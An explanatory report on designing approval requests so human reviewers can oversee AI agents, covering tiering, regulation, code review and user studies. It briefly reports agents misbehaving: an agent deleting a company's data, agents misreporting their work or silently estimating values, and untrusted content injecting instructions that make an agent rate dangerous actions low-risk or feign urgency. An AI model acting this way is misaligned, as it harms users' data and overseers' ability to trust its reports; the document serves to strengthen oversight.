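For the database script, suppose recovering from a bad deletion takes 4 hours with a working backup and 200 hours without one. The fuller request is then worthwhile with or without a backup if 1% of such scripts are harmful, but only without one if 0.1% are. Testing the backup first takes mostly computer time and can save the reviewer some reading.

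### When explanation isn't enough

For very sensitive work, both of the requests that the rule compares may be inadequate. With the consequence view, people still approved 24.2% of the malicious proposals. If 1% of proposals are harmful and each could cause 1,000 hours of work, the average proposal carries an expected loss of 2.4 hours after review. Another half-minute of reading is trivial by comparison, but it may not reduce the loss much.

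A second reviewer might. Suppose that everything the first reviewer approves goes to another person, who sees the same request and makes mistakes independently. Unsafe approvals would fall from 24.2% to 5.8%, but legitimate approvals would also fall, from 85.8% to 73.7%. With the same costs as before, the thresholds would be:

| Share of proposals that are harmful | Loss above which a fuller request is worthwhile | Loss above which a second reviewer is also worthwhile |
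|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 1% | 3.1 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 31 hours | 98 hours |

The last column is optimistic, because two people who read the same request tend to miss the same things. If the request leaves out the invoices, neither will think of them. Each may also be less careful because the other is checking. A second reviewer would help more if they knew something different, as the support manager does, and didn't see the first reviewer's decision before making their own.

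The rule also requires putting a price on the harm, which makes little sense for a death or a serious injury. For work that risks either, it is more useful to ask whether the agent should be able to propose the action at all.

### What to add as sensitivity rises

The request for the 1,240 deletions already shows the instruction, the exact action, its effects and the gaps in the evidence. For more sensitive work, it could add or expand the following:

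| Addition | In the database example |
|---|---|
| Worst case | "30 paying customers and an unknown number on free trials lose their accounts, and the billing system emails them" |
| Means of reversal | "Restoring the accounts took 50 minutes in a test. It won't recall any emails" |
| Rejected alternatives | "Deactivate the accounts for a month. According to the AI, this would leave the clean-up unfinished" |
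| Missing evidence | "Nobody has tested how the billing system reacts. A test would take about an hour" |
| Second reviewer | "The administrator checks the script, and support checks the 30 names" |

Unlike an effects report, the worst case includes effects on systems that a trial run couldn't reach, such as the billing system. It should be specific to the action rather than a general warning of "possible data loss".

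A statement that an action is reversible should include how long reversal would take, what it would not repair and when it would stop being possible. "There is a backup" would have been true but not enough for PocketOS, whose backups were on the same volume as the data an AI agent deleted.

Alternatives matter more for sensitive work because a safer one reduces the possible loss. If the company deactivates the accounts for a month, a customer who can't log in will probably complain, and support can reactivate the account in a minute. The reviewer then doesn't have to be certain about all 1,240 accounts. A reviewer can easily see that the agent's reason for rejecting this option ("it would leave the clean-up unfinished") is weak.

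The right response to missing evidence should also depend on sensitivity. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record and had the software block every action it couldn't assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. They suggest sending such cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing. For a change to a practice database, that would waste the person's time, and the agent could go ahead without review. For the live database, the reviewer should be able to request the missing test before deciding.

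IMDA suggests that companies could require reviewers to write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. This makes reviewers stop and think, much like the designs that have people decide before they see an AI's answer. But a reviewer can copy the agent's explanation. A specific question, such as "Which of these 30 customers did you check?", would be harder to answer without having checked any.

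### Sorting actions into tiers

Nobody can work out a break-even loss for every command, so companies sort actions into tiers in advance. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business automation company, did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

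| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The employee who made the request confirms the result. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Repairing a connection between two systems | The agent writes up the probable cause and a proposed fix, and an engineer has to approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes | The agent doesn't do these at all |

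The amount of explanation is greatest in the middle of the tier scale, where a person has to decide. Tier 3 needs no approval request because Dayos doesn't trust the agent with that work yet.

Dayos treats every Tier 1 action as reversible, but this is doubtful for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but can't undo what the person has read in the meantime. Access requests for confidential files should therefore move up a tier.

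Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a similar division in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, informs someone of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. Each approval request should include the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and the history of earlier steps. Given the evidence on stated reasons, the reasoning is the least reliable of these four, and the reliability of the impact assessment depends on its source.

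The agent shouldn't choose the tier. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that a language model that has read untrusted content could be tricked into rating a dangerous action as low-risk. AWS recommends fixed rules based on the type of action and what it affects, plus warning signs such as an unusual time of day or a burst of requests. These rules could miss a harmful `make clean`, since its type looks harmless. If the software also used the effects observed in a trial run, it could move any command that deletes source code into the highest tier.

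The Singapore framework also describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Approval for edits lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. These tiers seem the wrong way round, because a reviewer can see an edit's changes in a diff but may not be able to tell what a command will do. Tencent partly compensates by having CodeBuddy ask again when a previously approved command looks suspicious.

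CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. Its explanation of a database backup command describes the backup as a read-only operation that won't change the original data. This helps a reviewer who is worried about damage. But the command also creates a complete copy of the database in a backup folder, and if the database contains customer records, the reviewer needs to know who can open that folder. Someone who writes a request with only one kind of sensitivity in mind can easily overlook another.

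### The American test for medical software

US law has an unusually direct test of whether software explains enough. Software that helps clinicians make decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that it must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, interprets the test in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and recommends that the software or its documentation provide:

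- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, and how good that information has to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including what data they used and how well it performed;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected values.

The first three can stay the same from patient to patient. They help a doctor judge how far to trust the software in general, for example by showing that the developers never tested it on children. Only the fourth helps the doctor decide about the current patient. Information about an AI agent could be divided the same way, into a standing document about the agent and a short approval request for each action.

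The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant information first, with more detail available. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the 2026 revision moved the test's exclusion of software for time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. The third criterion is about supporting a clinician's judgment instead of replacing it. The FDA's reason for the exclusion is now that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The practical result is much the same, and the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

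Software that fails the test remains a medical device, subject to whatever device rules apply, though it isn't illegal for that reason. The regulator may therefore have to review the software if clinicians can't check its recommendations themselves.

However, the test is about what the software is intended to make possible, and developers can pass it without showing that clinicians catch mistakes. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. This is a considerable gap, since clinicians in the earlier experiment on respiratory failure followed a biased model even when highlights on the X-ray gave them a chance to notice the problem. (Software that analyzes X-rays fails a different criterion and is a device in any case.)

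### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems but doesn't list what a reviewer must see before each decision. *Article 13*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The systems must also come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. These are mainly duties to inform the organization, so a company could meet them with a good manual even if its staff see poor approval requests.

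Besides the abilities described earlier, such as interpreting and overriding the output, Article 14 requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's text. In effect, this requires review to vary with the sensitivity of the work, but it doesn't set the amount of review.

The article sets a specific rule for one case, systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match could do a great deal of harm in those settings.

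Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products. The articles will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

More detail should come from technical standards. The European Commission has requested standards on transparency and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Late standards were one reason for the postponement.

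### Official advice on agents

Singapore's framework applies more directly to everyday approval of an agent's actions. IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, for instance on purchases above a certain price.

IMDA wants requests to be short and to make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. This fits the earlier evidence on logs. IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score, which would help only if someone has tested how often actions with a given score are wrong.

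In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued their first joint guidance on AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The agencies advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize reversibility and containing damage over efficiency (quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*). This gives reviewers a reason to prefer a slower action they can undo, even when the explanation for a faster, irreversible one is convincing.

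### Emergencies that leave no time to read

Suppose an agent notices at 3 a.m. that an account is copying the software company's customer database to an unknown address. The agent proposes suspending the account, but the copying continues while the administrator reads the proposal. The account may belong to an attacker or to a new backup service that nobody told the agent about.

The break-even rule normally counts a second of reading as a second of the reviewer's time, but in an emergency the delay can do far more harm. If each second of delay does as much harm as 100 seconds of lost work, the 16.9 extra seconds for the consequence view count as 1,690, and the threshold at 1% rises from 3.1 hours to about 154. Even that is too low, because wrongly rejecting a good proposal would also do more harm than usual.

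Simply shortening the explanation isn't safe. The FDA notes that people are more likely to rely too heavily on automated suggestions in urgent situations, because they don't have time to consider anything else. Its examples separate similar software by urgency, so a program that recommends care for chronic back pain may avoid device regulation, but one that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury doesn't.

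Much of the explaining can happen before an emergency. After reading about past false alarms and testing how to restore an account, an administrator could authorize the agent to suspend any account that copies more than a certain amount of data. During an emergency, the agent would then be applying a rule that someone has already reviewed. The rule should allow only a temporary step, such as suspension, and leave deletion until someone has time to investigate.

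If no rule covers the case, the request should contain only what could change the decision: "Suspend the account *nightly-copy*? You can restore it with one click. If this is the real backup, tonight's backup will fail." The full evidence should be ready when the administrator later has to decide whether to restore the account.

Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if no reviewer answers. IMDA recommends denying the action, and AWS suggests trying a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe option, which usually means blocking the action. Blocking is right for deletions and payments, but blocking the agent's proposal to suspend the suspicious account would let the copying continue. The default should be the option that is easier to undo if it turns out to be wrong, which here is suspension, because restoring an account is easier than getting stolen data back.

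The deadline shouldn't come from the agent alone. An attacker could plant an instruction that makes a harmful action look urgent, or the agent could misjudge the urgency on its own. A monitoring system that independently records the copying would be better evidence that the reviewer has to hurry.

### Explanations that would expose secrets

A full explanation can leak sensitive data. The reviewer may not have permission to see the data, or the review request may arrive by email or chat, where other people can read it. The software may also keep a copy of each request for years. If an agent proposes to correct 12 salaries, a list of old and new amounts would give the reviewer the best evidence, but it would also do the most damage if it went to the wrong person.

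The software can keep the evidence out of the notification. AWS recommends storing it separately and showing it in the same signed-in application where the reviewer approves or rejects the action. If the reviewer has to answer by email, the email can include a short-lived link to the evidence. This is less secure, because anyone who is forwarded the email before the link expires may be able to open it too.

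Reviewers often don't need to see the secret. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the reviewer has to know that the file contains raw invoice rows, but not what is in them. A reviewer who is told "this script reads a file of 12 passwords" can question the script without seeing any passwords. Support needs to know the names of the 30 paying customers and that they have paid, but not how much.

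IMDA describes a stricter arrangement at Terminal 3, a data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside protected hardware. The agent receives only meaningless reference codes and general reasons why an entry needs attention, so it can't reveal a salary in its explanation. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets limits, including which records the agent may use and the largest total it may pay, and the hardware checks each action against these limits.

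These limits prevent large mistakes but not every small one. If one employee's pay doubles and another's falls by the same amount, the total stays under the ceiling. The agent can't explain the change because it has never seen either salary. Someone allowed to see the salaries has to check, or the protected system has to report something like "two salaries changed by more than 20%" without giving the amounts.

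Hiding a value makes the request harder to verify. A reviewer who reads "bank details match last month's" has to trust the software that compared them. For sensitive payments, a second reviewer with full access could check a few of the hidden values while the first reviewer judges the rest of the request.

The request should also show whether missing information is hidden or nobody has it. A reviewer who reads "not tested" can ask for a test, and one who reads "amounts hidden, finance can view them" knows whom to ask. If the request leaves both blank, the reviewer may assume there was nothing to report.

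## How explanation should vary with the size of the change

With the old test accounts gone, the software company asks its agent to stop new ones from piling up. The agent proposes a change of 1,400 lines in 38 files and describes it as "Marks test accounts and cleans them up automatically." Of these lines, 1,150 only give an existing database field a clearer name. Another 90 add a "test account" checkbox to the form that staff use to edit customer records, and 159 create a program that deletes every ticked account at night. The remaining line gives that program permission to delete from the live customer table.

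A change like this is hard to review because it takes a long time to read and its parts affect each other. The checkbox and the nightly program each look sensible alone, but with both in place, a staff member who ticks the wrong box will delete a real customer overnight. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the size of the change, because *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five files form 10 pairs, and 38 files form 703. In most pairs, the two files don't affect each other, but a reviewer has to know the code to tell which ones do.

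A summary of a large change leaves out almost everything if it is short enough to read. The agent's description is accurate, but nobody could guess from it that the change includes permission to delete customers.

### Lines, components and steps

"Size" can mean the number of lines changed, the number of components touched, or the number of steps the agent took. More lines mean more reading. More components, such as the billing system or the customer form, require the reviewer to know more and consider more interactions. More steps give the agent more chances to make a mistake that the final result doesn't reveal. The script for the 1,240 deletions might be only 20 lines long, but it affects both accounts and invoices, and its rule comes from a guide the agent read ten steps earlier.

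None of these measures shows how much harm a change could do. The 1,150 lines of renaming are tedious to read, but software can easily check them by reversing the renaming and confirming that the result matches the old code exactly. The reviewer then only has to think about what the check can't cover, such as a spreadsheet outside the project that still uses the old name. The permission takes five seconds to read, but it means a mistake in the nightly program could delete any customer. Because the possible loss is large, the permission deserves a full explanation under the earlier break-even rule.

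### What makes human code hard to review

Programmers reviewed each other's changes long before AI agents wrote any. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft employees as they reviewed code, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most common reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Another 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code.

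The share of comments about defects doesn't show what share of defects reviewers caught, since a change with few bugs gives them little to report. But the interviews suggest that reviewers rarely found deep problems because their main difficulty was understanding the change. Programmers rated finding defects as the goal that required the most understanding. Some interviewees complained that reviewers comment on formatting because it is easy, and miss security problems in the same code.

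Ninety-one percent of the programmers surveyed said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. One pointed out that reviewing a small change to unfamiliar code often means reading much more code than the change contains. A change's line count can therefore badly underestimate the review work, especially when an agent wrote the surrounding code and nobody on the team knows it well.

Reviewers wanted descriptions to explain what had changed and why, but some found the ones they got incomplete or misleading. They talked to the author in person about 20% to 40% of the time. A good description matters more when an agent made the change, because approval requests rarely let the reviewer ask a question while the action is on hold.

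Programmers often hear that they should review no more than a few hundred lines of code at a time. This advice comes from a study of reviews at Cisco, but a vendor of code-review software published the study, so treating the number as a precise limit would be unwise.

Google's practice is consistent with the general idea. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 9 million reviewed changes at Google and found that the median change was 24 lines long and about 90% touched fewer than 10 files. Small changes typically received their first feedback in less than an hour, and very large ones in about five hours. Google strongly encourages small changes but makes exceptions for large deletions and automated restructuring of code, much like the renaming above.

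The number of comments rose with the size of the change, but not by much. It peaked at an average of 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per 100 lines. Sadowski and colleagues also cite earlier research in which larger changes received fewer useful comments. This fits the idea that reviewers skim large changes, though large changes may also differ in other ways, such as containing more repetitive code. The agent's 1,400-line change is about 58 times the median size at Google.

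### How agents' code changes fare

On GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code, people and agents propose changes through *pull requests*. A pull request contains a diff and a description, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Researchers can study pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset that contains 932,791 of them from agents, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

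*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which, for every agent studied, maintainers were less likely to merge larger pull requests. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger pull requests also have more merge conflicts, which happen when two people or agents have changed the same code in incompatible ways. The merge rate doesn't show why maintainers reject large changes. They may reject a change because it is wrong, because nobody has time to understand it, or because it no longer fits the project.

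The number of commits (saved stages of the work) is less consistently related to acceptance. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that each additional commit was associated with 2.11 times the likelihood of merging for GitHub's Copilot, but with about 7% lower odds for Devin. An extra commit could mean that the agent struggled or that it responded to a reviewer's comments.

Overall acceptance rates vary widely with the agent and the sample:

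- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that maintainers merge 84.3% of Claude's pull requests, 73.5% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 43% of Devin's.
- In an earlier study cited by *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests but merged only 54.9% of those without further changes. That means fewer than half went in exactly as proposed.
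- In a study of agents' bug fixes that *VeeReview* cites, maintainers rejected 46.41%.

A change can be merged without anyone understanding it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from more than half initially to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's. Automated reviewers may account for some of this drop, since they appear more often on agents' pull requests than on people's. Most rejected pull requests from agents received no comments on specific lines, according to research by Hindi and colleagues cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, so agents and their users often have no detailed account of what was wrong.

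There is less evidence about the quality of descriptions. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) cites research by Peralta and colleagues in which some rejections reflected a missing rationale and not necessarily faulty code. It also cites Sayagh's finding that Copilot's pull requests did better when the original task description was short, limited in scope and explicit about the relevant files. That finding is about the agent's instructions, so it supports giving agents smaller tasks more directly than it supports writing better descriptions of the results.

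### A reasonable process with a wrong step

Agents that browse the web produce long execution records, which are as hard to review as long diffs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make these records easier to check. They ran three studies, each with 12 people who worked at a large technology company and had used agents before. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier, which lists the agent's steps alongside summaries and screenshots.

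In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, but the cart contained only two.

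Participants found the records long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter versions. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps. A *citation* version explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished tasks, two-thirds of which had wrong answers:

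| Version | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

Each version came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants most often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves.

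An outline of the process misleads people because it shows the agent's approach but not how well the agent carried it out. Suppose one agent looks up the right date for a museum visit and another looks up the wrong one. Both give the outline "opened the museum's website, checked the price for the date, added up the tickets". A reviewer who agrees with the approach has no reason to suspect the second agent. The outline "read the naming guide, found the matching accounts, tested the script on a backup" also describes a sensible way to remove test accounts, whether the guide dates from 2021 or last week.

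However, participants also struggled when they couldn't see the process at all. With the specification, they turned to the full record more often to work out how the pieces fitted together. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore combined the specification with the full record. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant step and screenshot.

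Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the redesigned record and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The results were disappointing:

| | Original record | Redesigned record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

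Participants found errors faster but were barely more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With so few participants, even the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy.

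The green ticks probably explain part of the misplaced confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand. They ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record indicated it was met, even if it wasn't, because an automated version would depend on the same record. Each tick looked like an independent check but repeated the agent's claim. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

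A tick in an approval request should therefore mean that something other than the agent has checked the fact. The list of assumptions seems worth keeping because participants liked it, a couple of them used it to find errors, and for a long task it is much shorter than the record.

### Finding the steps that matter

Most of a long record doesn't affect the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records of agents' web tasks and judged that only about a quarter of the steps, on average 3 out of 12, were needed to verify the answer. The rest were routine navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

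The program HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the web pages an agent's answer is based on. It then reopens each page as the agent left it, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The reopened page shows that the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user can correct the location on that page and see the right results without starting again.

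Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary interface with source links. Both gave access to the full record. When people reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Overall, they submitted the right answer 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, these rates were 67.9% and 60.7%.

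Confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 and, as in the previous study, it rose much more clearly than accuracy. Despite the better evidence, some participants still made the "reasonable process" mistake. Zhang and colleagues noticed that they checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly.

HANSEL also misses some of the evidence. It found 86.3% of the pages that the researchers had marked as necessary, so a reviewer who reads only its selection may sometimes miss the page with the mistake. But a short selection makes it easy to notice when an answer has no evidence behind it, which a long record would hide. For example, when an agent answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from memory, its list of supporting pages was empty.

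Both experiments tested methods for checking the agent's work after it had finished. A reviewer could use the same methods before approving an action that depends on earlier research, such as a purchase or an application for the Detroit apartment. The methods are less useful for judging what the action itself will do.

### When an agent should stop for a check

A long record is also easier to review in parts if the agent pauses along the way. Frequent pauses waste the user's time, but if the agent never pauses, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off.

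An initial observation of eight people supervising agents found a common pattern. People *confirm* whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, they *diagnose* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning, *correct* the first wrong step, and wait while the agent *redoes* everything from there.

A simplified version of the model shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose that the agent pauses every *n* steps and that each step is right with probability *p*. Confirming takes *c* seconds, inspecting a step takes *d*, and redoing a step takes *r*. The expected extra time for each block of *n* steps is

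$$E(n) = c + \sum_{m=1}^{n} p^{\,m-1}(1-p)\,\big[\,m\,d + (n-m+1)\,r\,\big]$$

The factor before the brackets is the chance that the first mistake happens at step *m*. The person then inspects *m* steps to find it, and the agent redoes that step and the rest of the block. With longer blocks, the person confirms less often, but each block is more likely to contain a mistake, and each mistake spoils more work.

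Zhou and colleagues simulate an image-editing task with 16 steps, where *c* is 10 seconds, *d* is 3 and *r* is 10. With those values, the simplified formula gives the following extra time for the whole task:

| When the agent pauses | Each step is right 91% of the time | Each step is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 179 s | 162 s |
| Every 4 steps | 82 s | 45 s |
| Every 8 steps | 86 s | 29 s |
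| Only at the end | 107 s | 27 s |

Pausing every four steps is the best of these options for the less reliable agent, while a single check at the end is enough for the more reliable one. The full model leads to the same conclusion at 99%. It also lets the reliability and duration of each step vary, and allows for further mistakes after a correction. It works backward from the last step to find the best places to pause, so checks cluster around the steps where the agent is most likely to fail.

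In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with pauses chosen by the model, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Pauses cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the pauses.

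The pauses also made each check easier. The average check took 38% less time because people only had to consider the most recent steps. For someone reviewing a large change, this may matter more than the time saved by redoing less work.

Pausing would probably save less time in everyday use, because every run in the main comparison contained a mistake. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues used in the model, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and pauses would only slow those runs down. The case for pausing to save time gets weaker as agents become more reliable.

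Another assumption of the model is that people recognize a mistake whenever they check. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 tasks, and participants in the experiments with longer records missed far more. People who approve a faulty block will tend to treat it as settled, so a badly explained pause can make a mistake harder to find later.

Finally, the model accounts only for time. It assumes the agent can redo a wrong step, which isn't true when the step deletes a customer record or sends an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. A pause before an irreversible step can be worthwhile even if it saves no time.

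### What to add as a change grows

A request should grow with the change, but not in proportion, or nobody will read it. This is a reasonable progression, along with the evidence for it:

| Size of the change | What the request should include | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen lines in one component | The diff and the observed effects | Most changes at Google are about this size. Observed effects helped an AI approver in the Caper experiment |
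| Several components | Also the purpose, a map of the affected parts and a suggested reading order | Reviewers at Microsoft wanted to know the purpose. The studies above don't test the map or the reading order |
| Too much to read carefully in one sitting | A plan to approve first, then separate pieces to judge | Pauses saved time in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. It didn't test whether people catch more harmful changes |

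A change with few lines can still belong further down the table if it touches many components or follows a long series of steps.

The map should show which parts of the system the change affects, and software should build it from the code, not from the agent's description. It shouldn't outline the agent's steps, since the flowchart of steps did worst in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

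A reading order should put the riskiest part of the change first. Without one, some reviewers start with the files they know best, as Bacchelli and Bird observed. That helps them orient themselves, but they may be tired by the time they reach an unfamiliar file that adds a new permission.

Approving a plan first helps people correct misunderstandings before the agent has written 1,400 lines. This is consistent with the large savings from catching early mistakes, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. But a reasonable plan can still be carried out badly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

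Approving a plan therefore shouldn't count as approving the result. The later request should list where the agent departed from the plan. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that one reason developers step in is that the agent has changed more than they requested, and this list would make such changes much easier to spot.

Splitting a change into pieces gives the reviewer less to understand at once, but it also creates more requests, which can lead to habituation. It can also hide a harmful combination, because each piece may look fine on its own, as with the cumulative violations described earlier. The checkbox and the nightly program would each pass if reviewed separately. After judging the pieces, the reviewer needs one more short request that shows what the pieces do together.

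### The nightly clean-up in pieces

The software company's agent could start with a plan of four sentences, one of which reads, "A program will delete ticked accounts every night without asking anyone." The database administrator might well object to that sentence before the agent writes any code. If the administrator accepts the plan, the agent could submit the change like this:

| Piece | Size | What the reviewer sees |
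|---|---|---|
| New field name | 1,150 lines in 29 files | The result of reversing the renaming: "The old code came back exactly. Not checked: reports outside this project" |
| Checkbox | 90 lines in 4 files | The purpose, the diff, a picture of the new form, and a list of who can use it |
| Nightly program and its permission | 160 lines in 5 files | The permission first, then the code, then the accounts the program deleted in a trial on last night's backup |
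| Everything together | No new lines | "Any of 45 staff members can tick the box. The program deletes the account that night, along with its invoices" |

The administrator can approve the renaming in a minute, though it makes up more than four-fifths of the change. Most of the review time goes to the 160 lines that can delete customer accounts. The last row shows the danger of a wrong tick. A simple fix would be to have the program wait 30 days and send support a list of the accounts before deleting them.

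The company could have divided the original 1,240 deletions too, even though the script was short. The agent could have started with 20 accounts that belonged to the company's own developers, then paused. The administrator would then have learned whether the billing system emails people when their accounts disappear, which the trial on the backup couldn't show, and any emails would have gone only to colleagues.
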